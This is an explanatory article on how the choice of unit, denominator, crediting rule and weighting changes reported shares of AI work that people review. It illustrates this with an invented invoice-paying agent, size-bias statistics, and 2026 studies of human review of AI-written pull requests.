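# How the choice of unit changes the measured share of AI work that people review

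## What does a "percent reviewed" figure count?

Review coverage is the share of an AI system's work that a person has reviewed, usually given as a single percentage. Companies that use AI to write software, answer customers or pay suppliers sometimes publish this figure, and outside researchers compute it from public records.

A "percent reviewed" figure depends on what the organisation chose to count. For the same week of work and the same human review, an analyst who counts finished documents can correctly report a figure above 80 percent, while another who counts each step the AI took to produce them can correctly report one below 1 percent.

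In its simplest form the figure is a fraction:

review coverage = reviewed items ÷ all items

Suppose an AI drafts 50 letters for a housing office in one week and a manager reads 20 of them. Coverage is 20 ÷ 50, or 40 percent. That figure depends on four choices. The unit is the letter rather than, say, the sentence. The denominator is all 50 drafts, including any that the office never posted. Under the crediting rule, a letter counts as reviewed once the manager has read its text, whether or not she opened the attachments. The weight is the same for every letter, whether it confirmed an appointment or ended a tenancy.

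### The unit

The unit is whatever the organisation counts as one item of work. Common units range from a fragment of a word to a complete assignment. Some involve agents, which are AI systems that use tools to take actions towards a goal.

| Unit | One item is | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Token | a short piece of text, often part of a word, that a language model reads and writes | "ship" in "shipping" |
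| Line | one row of text in a file, the usual measure of code | the row of a program that sets the sales tax rate |
| Document | a text that people send, file or keep as one piece | a letter to a tenant |
| Pull request | a proposed set of code changes that someone submits for merging into a project | a repair to a broken login button |
| Agent action (also "tool call") | one use of a tool by an agent | sending one email |
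| Decision | a choice between alternatives that affects what happens next, whether or not anyone records it separately | refusing a refund |
| Transaction | a recorded exchange or transfer that has a value | a payment of 40 euros to a plumber |
| Whole task | everything between a request to the AI and the delivered result | planning and booking a weekend trip |

The available records often determine which unit an analyst can use. For example, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by the AI developer Anthropic, studies how people supervise agents that run on the company's Claude models. Anthropic sees its customers' agents only as separate requests, which it cannot reliably link into sessions, so for them it counts agent actions. It has complete sessions from Claude Code, its own coding agent, so there it can also count turns. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until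 it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

Most of the units nest inside larger ones. A task contains agent actions, and an action contains the tokens the model wrote to carry it out. A pull request contains lines, and lines contain tokens. The nesting is not exact, because an agent may rewrite one line in five separate actions, and many of its tokens go into plans and abandoned drafts that never reach the delivered document. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) uses a larger unit, the "contribution", which is a piece of research work defined by its purpose and effect. A single contribution may span many pull requests or hundreds of agent runs.

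Decisions and transactions don't fit into this order. When an agent books a trip, its decision to take the train rather than the plane shapes dozens of later actions and may have no action of its own. In a reply to a refund request, the single token "no" can be the whole decision, and a decision to leave something out may produce no text at all. One press of a payment button can complete three transactions by paying for a ticket, a hotel room and an insurance policy. A single bank transfer may need separate actions to draft, submit and release it, perhaps in different tasks on different days. Converting a count of reviewed actions into a count of reviewed decisions therefore requires looking at what each action did.

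### The denominator, the crediting rule and the weight

The denominator is all the items of the chosen unit that a person could have reviewed in the period. Studies that use the pull request as their unit still differ in which ones they include. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company and counted 196,212 pull requests, including unmerged ones. Bodkin and colleagues studied public AI projects on GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. They included only pull requests merged within eight weeks of submission and ignored any review after those eight weeks.

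Limiting the denominator to AI work also requires identifying which work is AI's. He et al. used the company's own label for AI-written pull requests but could not observe how the company applied it. Bodkin et al. looked for traces of AI use and found them in 17 percent of pull requests by the end of their study, in mid-2026. They treat this as a minimum because a programmer can use AI on her own machine and leave no trace. Undetected AI work is left out of the denominator, and any review of it is left out of the numerator.

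The crediting rule determines when an item counts as reviewed. A lenient rule requires only that a person saw some part of the item, while a strict rule requires that they saw every part. Bodkin and colleagues count a pull request as reviewed once it has at least one formal review by a human other than its author, even if that reviewer opened only one file out of thirty. The strict rule is harder to apply because approvals don't record which lines the reviewer read. The choice of rule matters more for larger items, since the two rules will nearly always agree on a three-line change but may seldom agree on one of 5,000 lines.

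A "percent reviewed" figure depends on how much each item counts. If a manager checks one payment of 9,000 euros and skips nine others that total 1,000 euros, coverage is 10 percent by number and 90 percent by value. The 90 percent figure is a weighted coverage, in which each item counts in proportion to its value, length or another measure of size.

The way analysts combine groups also weights the figure, though less visibly. Pooling every pull request gives the busiest projects and people the most influence. Bodkin and colleagues found that people reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when they weighted by contributor instead. Part of the apparent difference between AI and human work therefore came from how much each contributor counted. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) summarises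 each repository (a project's store of code) before aggregating across repositories, so that large projects don't dominate. Anthropic samples individual actions by its customers' agents, and warns that this overrepresents long workflows with many repeated file edits.

### What counts as a review

An item is reviewed when a person other than its producer looks at it and could reject it. Someone who reads a letter after it has gone out, and cannot recall or correct it, has not reviewed it in this sense. A supervisor who could stop a payment but never opens the payment order has not reviewed it either.

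When an AI writes a report, the person who requested it is not its producer, so that person can review it by reading the draft and deciding whether to keep it. Studies of code usually apply a stricter rule, treating the developer who opened the pull request as its author, even if an AI wrote every line, and counting only review by a second person. Under that rule, a developer's careful reading of the AI's code before submitting it doesn't count as review.

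This definition does not require the reviewer to have understood the item. Bodkin and colleagues consider approval of AI-written output meaningless without comprehension, and they propose audits in which the responsible people explain their work aloud without help from an AI. Anthropic argues that effective oversight does not require a person to approve every action, provided that the person can step in when it matters. A coverage figure counts only whether reviews happened, so it cannot settle whether review without comprehension is oversight or whether oversight requires reviewing each item.

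### The traces that reviews leave

At any large scale, analysts rely on software records of approvals, comments, interruptions and automated checker output instead of watching people review. A review may or may not have produced any given record.

An approval click shows that someone with the power to reject an item let it pass, but not that they looked at it. He et al. separate silent approvals, which come without a comment, from substantive reviews, in which a person wrote at least one, though a single short remark is enough to count as substantive. Claude Code, an agent, asks users to approve each action by default, but they can switch on automatic approval, which lets actions through without a click.

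Researchers disagree about whether a pull request approved without comment counts as reviewed. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) classify every pull request without comments as not reviewed, because they see no empirical basis for telling a silent approval from no review. A study by He and colleagues counts a silent approval as a human review. About half of the pull requests at the company in that study received silent approvals, so the choice has a large effect on the share counted as reviewed.

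Comments are better evidence that a person looked, though people also write them for other purposes. Duma and colleagues sorted 11,118 human comments on pull requests that agents had opened in popular GitHub projects. About 28 percent were commands to an AI agent, and another 7 percent concerned other automation. A command to fix a particular fault suggests that someone read the code, but a command to rerun the tests does not. Duma and colleagues classed the remaining 65 percent as human review, a category that includes remarks like "thanks" and "lgtm" ("looks good to me"). They first tried to separate such remarks from real evaluation, but merged the two because their annotators disagreed so often.

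An interruption shows that a user was paying attention when they stopped the agent, but a user who watches closely and finds nothing wrong leaves no such trace. Anthropic found that more experienced Claude Code users used automatic approval more often and also interrupted more often. Someone counting approvals would conclude that these users supervised the agent less, while someone counting interruptions would conclude that they supervised it more.

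Checks by another AI are the easiest to mistake for human review because they appear in the same records. Bots produced about 38 percent of the review entries that He and colleagues collected, and review bots wrote about half of the comments. The researchers excluded automated accounts from the human counts, identifying them by their names, repetitive text and other habits, and settling doubtful cases by hand. Published figures do not always separate human and AI reviews. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, which introduces an AI reviewer for sale, reports that the share of the company's pull requests with "substantive review comments" rose from 16 to 54 percent after the tool came into use. The tool itself writes comments, so the increase does not necessarily mean that people read more of the code. ITPro's *Anthropic says ‘code review has become a bottleneck’* attributes the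 comments behind the 16 percent figure to human reviewers, a detail that Anthropic did not give alongside the figure.

Some reviews leave no trace in the data. Colleagues may review a change in a meeting, and a business may check an agent's output in a system that the AI provider cannot see. Estimates can also overstate human involvement. Anthropic had its own model read the context surrounding an agent's actions to estimate how often a person was involved. Manual checks showed that the model was nearly always right when it found no human involvement but sometimes reported involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats its estimates as upper bounds.

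### A public statement about approved code

Organisations may publish a high "percent reviewed" figure to reassure customers and regulators that people remain in charge of AI work, or a low one to help sell a remedy. Bodkin and colleagues want AI laboratories to publish measures of review to warn auditors where human attention may be running short.

In a widely repeated statement, Google's chief executive wrote that 75 percent of "all new code" at the company is now "AI-generated and approved by engineers", up from 50 percent the previous autumn (Pichai, 2026, *Cloud Next '26*). He gave this as an example of Google being "customer zero", the first user of the technology it sells to cloud customers.

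News outlets soon reported the approval as review. NDTV's *Sundar Pichai Reveals AI Now Generates 75% Of Google's New Code* says human engineers "reviewed" the code, and The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by* says human developers review it after the AI generates it. Jon Keegan of Sherwood News kept the word "approved" but applied it to all code, including the quarter outside Pichai's figure. These are natural readings. Engineers who approve code may well have read it, but Pichai did not say how they approved it.

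His 75 percent is a share of all new code, whereas review coverage is the share of AI-written code that engineers approved. If AI wrote exactly 75 percent of the new code and engineers approved all of it, coverage would be 100 percent. If AI wrote 80 percent and engineers approved all but 5 points of that, his statement would still be true, but coverage would be 75 ÷ 80, or about 94 percent.

Pichai does not specify the four choices either. He does not say whether Google measures code in lines, characters or whole changes. "All new code" might include tests, configuration files and drafts that engineers later deleted, or only code that entered Google's products. The approving engineer could be the person who instructed the AI or a colleague, and could have read the entire change or only a few lines. If Google measures by volume, a thousand lines of routine test data count a hundred times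 as much as ten lines that control who may log in.

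## How can one workflow be 82 percent reviewed and 0.3 percent reviewed?

Pichai gave his 75 percent figure without the quantities behind it, so nobody outside Google can recompute it in another unit. This section therefore uses an invented example in which every quantity is known. A company uses an agent to handle invoices from its suppliers.

### A month of invoices

In one month the agent handles 1,000 invoices and makes one payment for each. Of these, 900 are small, at $1,000 each, and 100 are large, at $41,000 each. The agent pays out $5.0 million in all.

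Handling one invoice is one whole task. In each task, the agent writes three documents: a record of what the supplier billed, a memo recommending whether to pay, and a notice to the supplier. It also makes four decisions: whether the invoice matches an order, which budget to charge, whether to pay, and when. A small invoice takes 20 actions and 10,000 tokens. A large one takes 70 actions and 110,000 tokens because it has many more items to compare with delivery records.

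The company requires a person to approve any payment above $10,000. For each large invoice, someone in the finance office reads the 600-token memo (about a page) and approves the payment. The approval covers one decision, whether to pay, and one action, sending the money. Nobody looks at the small invoices.

| What the analyst counts | Total | Part that the person reviewed | Coverage | Coverage if everything inside a touched task counts |
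|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of payments | $5,000,000 | $4,100,000 | 82% | 82% |
| Whole tasks | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 10% |
| Payments | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 10% |
| Documents | 3,000 | 100 | 3.3% | 10% |
| Decisions | 4,000 | 100 | 2.5% | 10% |
| Agent actions | 25,000 | 100 | 0.4% | 28% |
| Tokens | 20,000,000 | 60,000 | 0.3% | 55% |

People review 82 percent of the money the company's agent pays out and read 0.3 percent of what it writes. Both figures are true, so the company could cite the first to its bank and a critic could reply with the second.

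The two figures differ in how they weight invoices and in how much of each invoice they count as reviewed. The large invoices hold 82 percent of the money but 55 percent of the tokens, so weighting by tokens instead of dollars lowers coverage from 82 to 55 percent. Counting only the tokens the person read lowers it to 0.3 percent, because the person read 600 of the 110,000 tokens in a large task, or about one in 183, and 55 percent divided by 183 is 0.3 percent.

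Coverage by token is a rough measure of reading effort. If four tokens make about three words and the person reads 250 words a minute, the 100 memos take three hours to read. Reading all 20 million tokens would take about 1,000 hours. Coverage by value measures how much of the money a person had to review before it left the company.

The last column of the table counts everything in a task as reviewed, including the 109,400 tokens that nobody read, once a person has seen any part of it. This lenient rule doesn't change the figures for value, tasks and payments, because those already count a whole invoice as reviewed on the basis of one memo and one approval. Under a strict rule, the 10 percent for whole tasks would fall to zero, because the person saw only part of each. Document coverage would stay at 3.3 percent, because the person read each memo in full.

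An analyst could get another token figure by calculating the share of tokens that a person read in each task and then averaging those shares, much as *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* summarises each repository before combining them. The share is 0.55 percent for a large invoice and zero for a small one, and the average over all tasks is 0.05 percent. Pooling all the tokens gives a result about six times as high because the long tasks, the only ones with any review, then count for more.

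Regulators also count a document as reviewed when staff have read only part of it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must by law review each company that regularly reports to it at least once every three years. According to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Improved Documentation and Guidance Can Help Strengthen Corporation Finance's Disclosure Review Program* (2025), SEC accountants read at least the financial statements and related disclosures in each review, and staff consider the entire annual report only "in limited cases". The inspectors found that the SEC met the legal requirement, so its coverage over three years is 100 percent when counted by company. But companies report every year, so the requirement guarantees a review of only one annual report in three, and it doesn't guarantee that staff read any report in full.

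The SEC's figure is hard to convert into a finer unit afterwards. The SEC Office of Inspector General examined 43 of the annual-report reviews and found that staff had documented the scope of only about 40 percent. For the others, an analyst could not determine from the files which sections the staff had meant to read.

### How weighting changes the figure

Plain coverage, which counts every invoice once, differs from weighted coverage when people review larger invoices more often, or less often, than smaller ones.

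Statisticians measure this tendency with covariance, which is the average of the product of two quantities minus the product of their averages. It is positive when the two tend to be high together, and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low.

To derive the difference, write w for the weight of an item. Write r for whether a person reviewed it, with r = 1 for yes and r = 0 for no. The mean of r is then plain coverage. By definition,

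weighted coverage = sum of (w × r) ÷ sum of w

Dividing the top and bottom by the number of items turns both sums into means:

weighted coverage = mean of (w × r) ÷ mean of w

From the definition of covariance, the mean of (w × r) equals Cov(w, r) plus the mean of w times the mean of r. Substituting this into the line above gives

**weighted coverage = plain coverage + Cov(weight, reviewed) ÷ mean weight**

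In the invoice example, the mean payment is $5,000 and plain coverage is 0.10. The mean of (w × r) is $4.1 million ÷ 1,000, or $4,100. The covariance is therefore 4,100 − 5,000 × 0.10 = 3,600, and coverage by value is 0.10 + 3,600 ÷ 5,000 = 0.82.

The same formula reproduces the figures in the last column of the table, where a touched task gets full credit:

| Weight of each task | Mean weight | Covariance with review | Covariance ÷ mean weight | Weighted coverage |
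|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars | 5,000 | 3,600 | 0.72 | 82% |
| Tokens | 20,000 | 9,000 | 0.45 | 55% |
| Agent actions | 25 | 4.5 | 0.18 | 28% |
| Documents | 3 | 0 | 0 | 10% |

Every invoice has three documents, so weighting by documents gives the same share as counting invoices. Weighting by dollars produces the largest gap because a large invoice has 41 times the value of a small one, but only 11 times the tokens and 3.5 times the actions.

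An easy way to calculate weighted coverage in your head is to multiply plain coverage by the average weight of the reviewed items and divide by the average weight of all items. For dollars, that is 10 percent × $41,000 ÷ $5,000, which again comes to 82 percent.

The algebra comes from survey statistics, where the usual problem is that people who answer differ from people who don't. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, asked when a small random survey deserves more trust than a huge non-random dataset. He shows that the average of the recorded items minus the average of all items equals the covariance between an item's value and whether it was recorded, divided by the share recorded. For the invoices, the covariance is 3,600 and the share reviewed is 0.10, so the average reviewed payment is $36,000 above the overall average. The coverage formula uses the same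 covariance but divides it by the mean weight.

Meng calls his identity a "trivial variation" of one that Hartley and Ross used in 1954 to study ratio estimates. He stresses that it is exact and needs no assumption about probability. The coverage formula doesn't need one either, so it holds whether the finance office picked invoices by a rule, by lottery or by habit, provided the analyst knows the weights.

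### The chance that a person reviewed a random dollar

Both kinds of coverage can also be read as probabilities. The chance that a person reviewed a randomly chosen invoice is 10 percent. For a dollar chosen at random from the $5.0 million, the chance that a person reviewed the payment containing it is 82 percent.

Drawing by the dollar is an example of size-biased sampling, in which an item's chance of selection is proportional to its size. *Size bias, sampling, the waiting time paradox, and infinite divisibility* (2010) gives an everyday example in which 20 percent of the students who ate in a cafeteria say they sat alone, 30 percent at a table of two, 30 percent at a table of three and 20 percent at a table of four. If there were 100 students, they sat at 50 tables, and the 20 students who sat in fours took up five of them. A supervisor who stopped at just those five tables could report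 visiting 10 percent of the tables or 20 percent of the students.

*Size bias for one and all* (Arratia, Goldstein and Kochman, 2013) gives the general rule. The size-biased share of items of a given size is their ordinary share multiplied by that size and divided by the mean size. The paper also shows that a size-biased draw is at least as likely as an ordinary draw to exceed any given threshold.

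If people review every payment above an approval limit and none below it, the share of value they review is never lower than the share of payments they review, whatever the limit is and however the payments vary. The same is true if people review larger payments more often. A company with an ordinary approval limit therefore never looks worse by reporting the share of value instead of the share of payments.

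Size bias can also arise when nobody is trying to select large items. Arratia and colleagues recount a case from the statistician David Cox, who examined a standard way of measuring textile fibres. Workers gripped a bundle with a pincer and measured the fibres it caught, but the pincer tended to miss short ones. *Uniform convergence of the empirical cumulative distribution function under informative selection* (2012) describes a similar problem in surveys of people at a shopping mall or fishing on a shore, where interviewers are more likely to meet the people who stay longest.

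A manager who looks in on an agent at random moments would likewise find it working on long tasks disproportionately often. If every action in the invoice example takes the same time, the agent spends 28 percent of its working time on large invoices, though they are only 10 percent of all invoices. The manager would therefore find it working on a large invoice in about 28 percent of visits.

This effect is stronger when the sizes are more uneven. The average invoice is for $5,000, but the invoice containing a randomly drawn dollar averages $33,800. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) applies the same mathematics to gaps in an AI system's knowledge. A user's task is more likely to fall in a wide gap than in a narrow one, so the gaps users run into are wider, on average, than the gaps as a whole.

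An auditor who estimates coverage by value from a sample also has to allow for invoice size. Suppose the company keeps no central record of approvals, so the auditor picks ten invoices at random, finds out which ones a person approved, and divides the approved dollars by the total dollars in the ten. Over many such samples, the estimate averages about 56 percent, while the true figure is 82 percent. More than a third of the samples contain no large invoice, so they give an estimate of zero.

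Arratia and colleagues describe a remedy from the statistician Midzuno. The auditor draws the first invoice with probability proportional to its value, as if picking a random dollar and taking the invoice it belongs to, and draws the other nine at random from the rest. The same division then gives 82 percent on average, although any single sample of ten can be far off. Financial auditors who sample by monetary unit select every item by the dollar, not just the first.

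### How far apart the two figures can be

Suppose the finance office can do 100 reviews. Plain coverage is 10 percent, whichever invoices the staff choose. Reviewing only small invoices covers $100,000, or 2 percent of the value, while reviewing only large ones covers 82 percent. Each large invoice that replaces a small one adds 0.8 percentage points.

Choosing invoices at random gives 10 percent by value on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.3 points, so a month might come out at 6 or 14 percent by chance. A result near either end of the range from 2 to 82 percent would be practically impossible unless the selection favored small or large invoices.

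The shortcut for weighted coverage gives limits for any set of items. The average weight of the reviewed items cannot exceed the largest weight or fall below the smallest. Weighted coverage therefore lies between

plain coverage × smallest weight ÷ mean weight

and

plain coverage × largest weight ÷ mean weight

with 100 percent as a ceiling. In the example these limits are 10 percent × 1,000 ÷ 5,000 = 2 percent and 10 percent × 41,000 ÷ 5,000 = 82 percent. The company can reach both because it has at least 100 invoices of each size. If only 50 of the invoices were large, the staff would run out of them and have to fill the remaining 50 reviews with small ones. A change in the mix of invoices can therefore move the figure even when the review rule stays the same.

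Meng splits his gap into three factors, and the gap between weighted and plain coverage splits in a similar way. With p for plain coverage,

gap = correlation × √(p × (1 − p)) × relative spread

The correlation is between weight and review, and runs from −1 to 1. The relative spread is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. The payments have a standard deviation of $12,000, which gives a relative spread of 2.4. The staff reviewed exactly the large invoices, so the correlation is 1. Since √(0.1 × 0.9) is 0.3, the gap is 1 × 0.3 × 2.4 = 0.72.

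With the same number of reviews, the correlation cannot get close to −1. Reviewing only small invoices gives −0.11, because the staff leave 800 small invoices unreviewed along with all the large ones. Meng describes the same restriction for quantities that take only two values, and says it tightens as the shares approach zero or one. When staff review only a small share of a workload with a few very large items, their choice of items can therefore raise the weighted figure much more than it can lower it.

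The choice of weight hardly matters when the relative spread is small. The square-root factor in the formula is never more than 0.5, so the gap is at most half the relative spread. If an agent answers customer emails whose lengths have a relative spread of 0.2, and each reviewed email gets full credit, coverage by token and coverage by email can differ by at most 10 points. At 10 percent coverage, they can differ by at most 6 points.

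Payments often vary far more than emails, and real payments can vary more than those in the example. CHAPS, the UK's same-day system for high-value sterling payments, carries 0.4 percent of UK payments by number and 91 percent by value, excluding transfers inside payment firms, according to the Bank of England's *Payment and settlement statistics*. If people checked every CHAPS payment and no others, an analyst could report either figure as the share reviewed. Checking even 0.4 percent would be a lot of work, since CHAPS handled an average of 210,483 payments a day in 2025, together worth about £371 billion, according to the Bank of England's *Average daily RTGS settlement volumes* (RTGS, or real-time gross settlement, is the system that moves the money).

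Payment sizes vary widely even within CHAPS. The Bank of England reports an average payment of £1.7 million and a median, the middle payment by size, of £4,668. Payments between financial institutions make up 24 percent of the number and 73 percent of the value. A bank that checked only those payments would have a gap of 49 percentage points between the share it reviewed by number and the share it reviewed by value.

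### Any part of a task, or every part

Weighting matters when whole items differ in size. A separate problem is converting a share of parts into a share of wholes, such as the share of actions that people reviewed into the share of tasks. The result depends on the rule for crediting a task as reviewed and on how the reviewed actions are spread across tasks.

Suppose each task has k parts and a person reviews each part with probability p, independently of whether they review the others.

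Under the any-part rule, a task counts as reviewed unless the person missed every part of it. The chance of missing one part is 1 − p. The chance of missing all k is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times, so

**any-part coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k**

Under the every-part rule, the person must review all k parts, and the chance of that is p multiplied by itself k times:

**every-part coverage = p^k**

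The average invoice in the example takes 25 actions. With k = 25 the two rules give very different results:

| Share of actions reviewed | Tasks with at least one action reviewed | Tasks with every action reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 22% | almost 0% |
| 10% | 93% | almost 0% |
| 50% | almost 100% | almost 0% |
| 90% | almost 100% | 7% |
| 99% | almost 100% | 78% |

If each task takes 25 agent actions, a company whose staff review 10 percent of actions at random could report that people were involved in 93 percent of its tasks. If staff reviewed 90 percent of actions instead, the company could report only that people checked 7 percent of its tasks from start to finish. The two figures add up to 100 because 7 percent is both the chance that all 25 actions go unreviewed at the lower rate and the chance that all 25 are reviewed at the higher one.

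For half the tasks to count as reviewed, people must review only 2.7 percent of actions under the any-part rule, but 97.3 percent under the every-part rule. Longer tasks push these thresholds closer to zero and 100 percent. If people keep reviewing the same share of actions as agents take on longer tasks, coverage will therefore rise under the any-part rule and fall under the every-part rule.

The table simplifies by giving every task the average of 25 actions, while the invoices actually take 20 or 70. With the formulas applied to each size separately, reviewing 10 percent of actions reaches at least one action in 89 percent of tasks, slightly fewer than the 93 percent in the table. Reviewing 90 percent of actions covers every action in 11 percent of tasks instead of 7 percent. Nearly all of these fully reviewed tasks are small invoices, because the chance of reviewing all 70 actions in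 a large one is less than one in a thousand.

Larger tasks are also more likely to be touched, so the crediting rule brings back size bias. *On Set Size Distribution Estimation and the Characterization of Large Networks* (2012) uses the any-part formula for sampling sets of different sizes, and notes that a set that turns up in the sample is probably larger than average. Suppose the finance office used its 100 approvals on actions drawn at random from all 25,000. It would touch about 8 percent of the small invoices and 24 percent of the large ones, or about 94 tasks in all, and those tasks would hold about 21 percent of the money. Under its approval limit, the company reviews almost the same number of tasks, 100, but they hold 82 percent of the money.

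### When reviews come in clusters

People seldom review actions independently. Someone who opens a task tends to look at several of its steps, and someone in a hurry may look at none. This clustering brings the any-part and every-part figures closer together.

In the extreme case, a person reviews each task either completely or not at all. If all tasks have the same number of actions, reviewing 10 percent of the actions then means fully reviewing 10 percent of the tasks, and likewise for 90 percent. Both crediting rules give the same share as counting actions, and the figures of 93 and 7 percent no longer arise.

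The opposite arrangement spreads reviews as evenly as possible. If every task has 25 actions and people review one action in each, they review 4 percent of all actions but some part of every task. If they review all but one action in each task, they review 96 percent of actions but no task in full.

| How the reviews fall | Tasks touched when people review 4% of actions | Tasks completed when people review 96% of actions |
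|---|---|---|
| Whole tasks at a time | 4% | 96% |
| Independently at random | 64% | 36% |
| Spread evenly over tasks | 100% | 0% |

These extremes set limits that hold whether or not actions are reviewed independently. If every task has k actions and people review a share p of all actions, any-part coverage is at least p and at most k × p, capped at 100 percent. Every-part coverage is at most p and at least 1 − k × (1 − p), or zero if that is negative. With 25 actions per task and 10 percent of actions reviewed, people may have reviewed at least one action in anywhere from 10 to 100 percent of tasks.

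Most real review probably falls between reviewing whole tasks and reviewing actions at random. Suppose people ignore 80 percent of tasks and review a random half of the actions in the rest. They still review 10 percent of all actions, but they review at least one action in only about 20 percent of tasks, compared with 93 percent if review were random across all tasks. Now suppose they review 99 percent of the actions in nine out of ten tasks and 9 percent in the tenth. They review 90 percent of all actions, and they review every action in about 70 percent of tasks, compared with 7 percent if review were random. In both cases, the average rate is the same as under random review, and only its distribution among tasks differs.

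In the invoice example, the person approved one action in each of 100 tasks, which is the most tasks that 100 approvals can reach. The same person could instead have approved all 20 actions in each of five small invoices. Action coverage would still be 0.4 percent, but coverage by task would fall from 10 to 0.5 percent and coverage by value from 82 to 0.1 percent. Under the every-part rule for actions, the ranking reverses, because those five tasks would count as reviewed and none of the 100 large ones would. Which plan would catch more mistakes depends on where the mistakes are.

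Software settings can also concentrate approvals in a few tasks. If users approved every action by hand in one Claude Code session in ten and ran the others on automatic approval, reviewing 10 percent of actions would mean reviewing about 10 percent of tasks under either rule. To distinguish this pattern from approvals scattered over nearly every task, an analyst must know which task each action belonged to. Anthropic lacks that information for its customers' agents, so it cannot work out the number of reviewed tasks from the number of reviewed actions.

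## How much is reviewed when documents, pull requests or lines are counted?

Software projects keep unusually good records of review. Sites such as GitHub store each pull request with its author, size, comments and approvals, so an analyst can match each review to a change. Studies published in 2026 used such records to measure how much was reviewed inside one company, in popular public projects and at organisations that develop AI. They found that people reviewed between 16 and 89 percent of pull requests, and much of that variation comes from differences in what each study counted as a review.

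### Coverage while output triples

He and colleagues obtained one company's private records from January 2024 to April 2026. The company sells customer-support software to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told several hundred engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. By the end of the study the company attributed about 90 percent of its pull requests to AI, up from almost none.

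| Share of all pull requests with | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A substantive review (at least one human comment) | about 39% | about 21% |
| A silent approval only | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

The denominator includes both human-written and AI-written changes, so the 89 percent mostly covers code that people wrote and the 68 percent mostly covers code that AI wrote. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size, the AI-written ones were just as likely to get a human review and drew about 9 percent more human comments, which suggests that reviewers were not skipping the AI's work.

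What had changed for everyone was the volume. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, with only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. Combining that growth with the coverage figures gives a rough count of what happened to the work itself:

| Pull requests | Earlier | Later | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 310 | 3.1 times |
| With any human review | 89 | 211 | 2.4 times |
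| With a human comment | 39 | 65 | 1.7 times |
| With no human review | 11 | 99 | 9 times |

People at this company reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, while the number that nobody reviewed grew about ninefold. These multiples are approximate because the study gives the growth from January to April 2025 but not the months that the 89 percent covers.

Most of the extra reviews were silent approvals. The median reviewer kept commenting in about three reviews a month, but their silent approvals roughly doubled. There were 1.5 times as many reviewers, so if they commented at the same rate as before, there would be about 1.5 times as many substantive reviews, which is close to the 1.7 in the table. It therefore seems that commenting grew with the number of reviewers, while silent approvals grew with the amount of code.

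Changes that got a substantive review waited longer for it. Before the surge, a tenth of them took more than about 63 hours from first edit to merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. The same threshold for all merged pull requests peaked at 66 hours and then fell, because a growing share of changes skipped substantive review. Late in the study, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval.

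Reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests as human review declined. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but as weak evidence about quality in general. The share fell partly because total pull requests grew faster than reverts. They estimate that AI use raised reverts per developer by a factor of 1.4, but all pull requests by 1.8. The company may also have applied its AI label to safer changes. Counting reverts also leaves out defects that stay in the code, and code that works today but will be hard to maintain.

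### Who has to take part, and how

The recorded share is much lower in public projects. Duma and colleagues examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents wrote for GitHub projects with at least 100 stars, which users give to projects they like or want to find again. Only 38.6 percent had any recorded review. Of those, AI systems alone reviewed 59 percent, people alone reviewed 10 percent, and both took part in 31 percent. (The paper's text gives the last figure as 40 percent, but its counts of 4,034 out of 12,975 give 31 percent.) People therefore took part in recorded reviews of 15.9 percent of all the agents' pull requests.

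The researchers also looked separately at projects for which they had human-written pull requests as well. Subtracting these projects from the total shows what happened in the rest:

| Pull requests | Number | Any recorded review | Any human participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-written, all projects | 33,596 | 38.6% | 15.9% |
| Agent-written, projects with both kinds | 9,616 | 71.1% | 30.1% |
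| Human-written, the same projects | 5,574 | 65.5% | 30.8% |
| Agent-written, remaining projects | 23,980 | 25.6% | 10.2% |

Within the same projects, people took part in pull requests almost equally often whether an agent or a person had written the change. The overall figure is low because most of the agents' pull requests were in the remaining projects, where people took part in only one in ten.

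Duma and colleagues also report that people wrote 28.4 percent of the review comments on agents' pull requests. This figure measures who writes the comments, not how much AI work people review. In projects with both human and agent authors, human participation was about 30 percent for both kinds of pull request, yet people wrote 44 percent of the comments on human-written ones and only 28 percent of those on agent-written ones. Most of that difference came from the bots. People left 0.79 comments per human-written pull request and 0.66 per agent-written one, while AI systems left 1.00 and 1.74. If a company installs a review bot that comments more, the human share of comments will fall even if people review exactly as before.

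A different rule for crediting review gives a very different share for much the same pull requests. In *On Autopilot?*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) started from the same collection of AI-assisted pull requests, kept the closed ones, and added human-written ones from the same projects and period. They counted how many had no comment or review from anyone except bots and the person who opened the pull request. By their counts, about 44 percent of the AI-assisted pull requests had some outside human feedback, nearly three times the 15.9 percent that Duma and colleagues found. For human-written pull requests, the figures are 79 percent in *On Autopilot?* and 31 percent in Duma and colleagues' study.

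Approvals without comments probably explain much of the difference. GitHub stores an approval as a review even when the reviewer writes nothing. Gao and colleagues counted reviews as well as comments, while Duma and colleagues treated a pull request without comments as unreviewed. The samples also differ, since the human-written pull requests in the smaller study came from a sample matched to the agents' work.

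The rule about who opened the pull request matters as well. Gao and colleagues split the AI-assisted pull requests by account:

| Account that opened the pull request | Closed pull requests | Outside human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| A bot | 8,596 | 99% |
| A person working with AI | 23,765 | 25% |
| A person, no AI agent identified | 169,250 | 79% |

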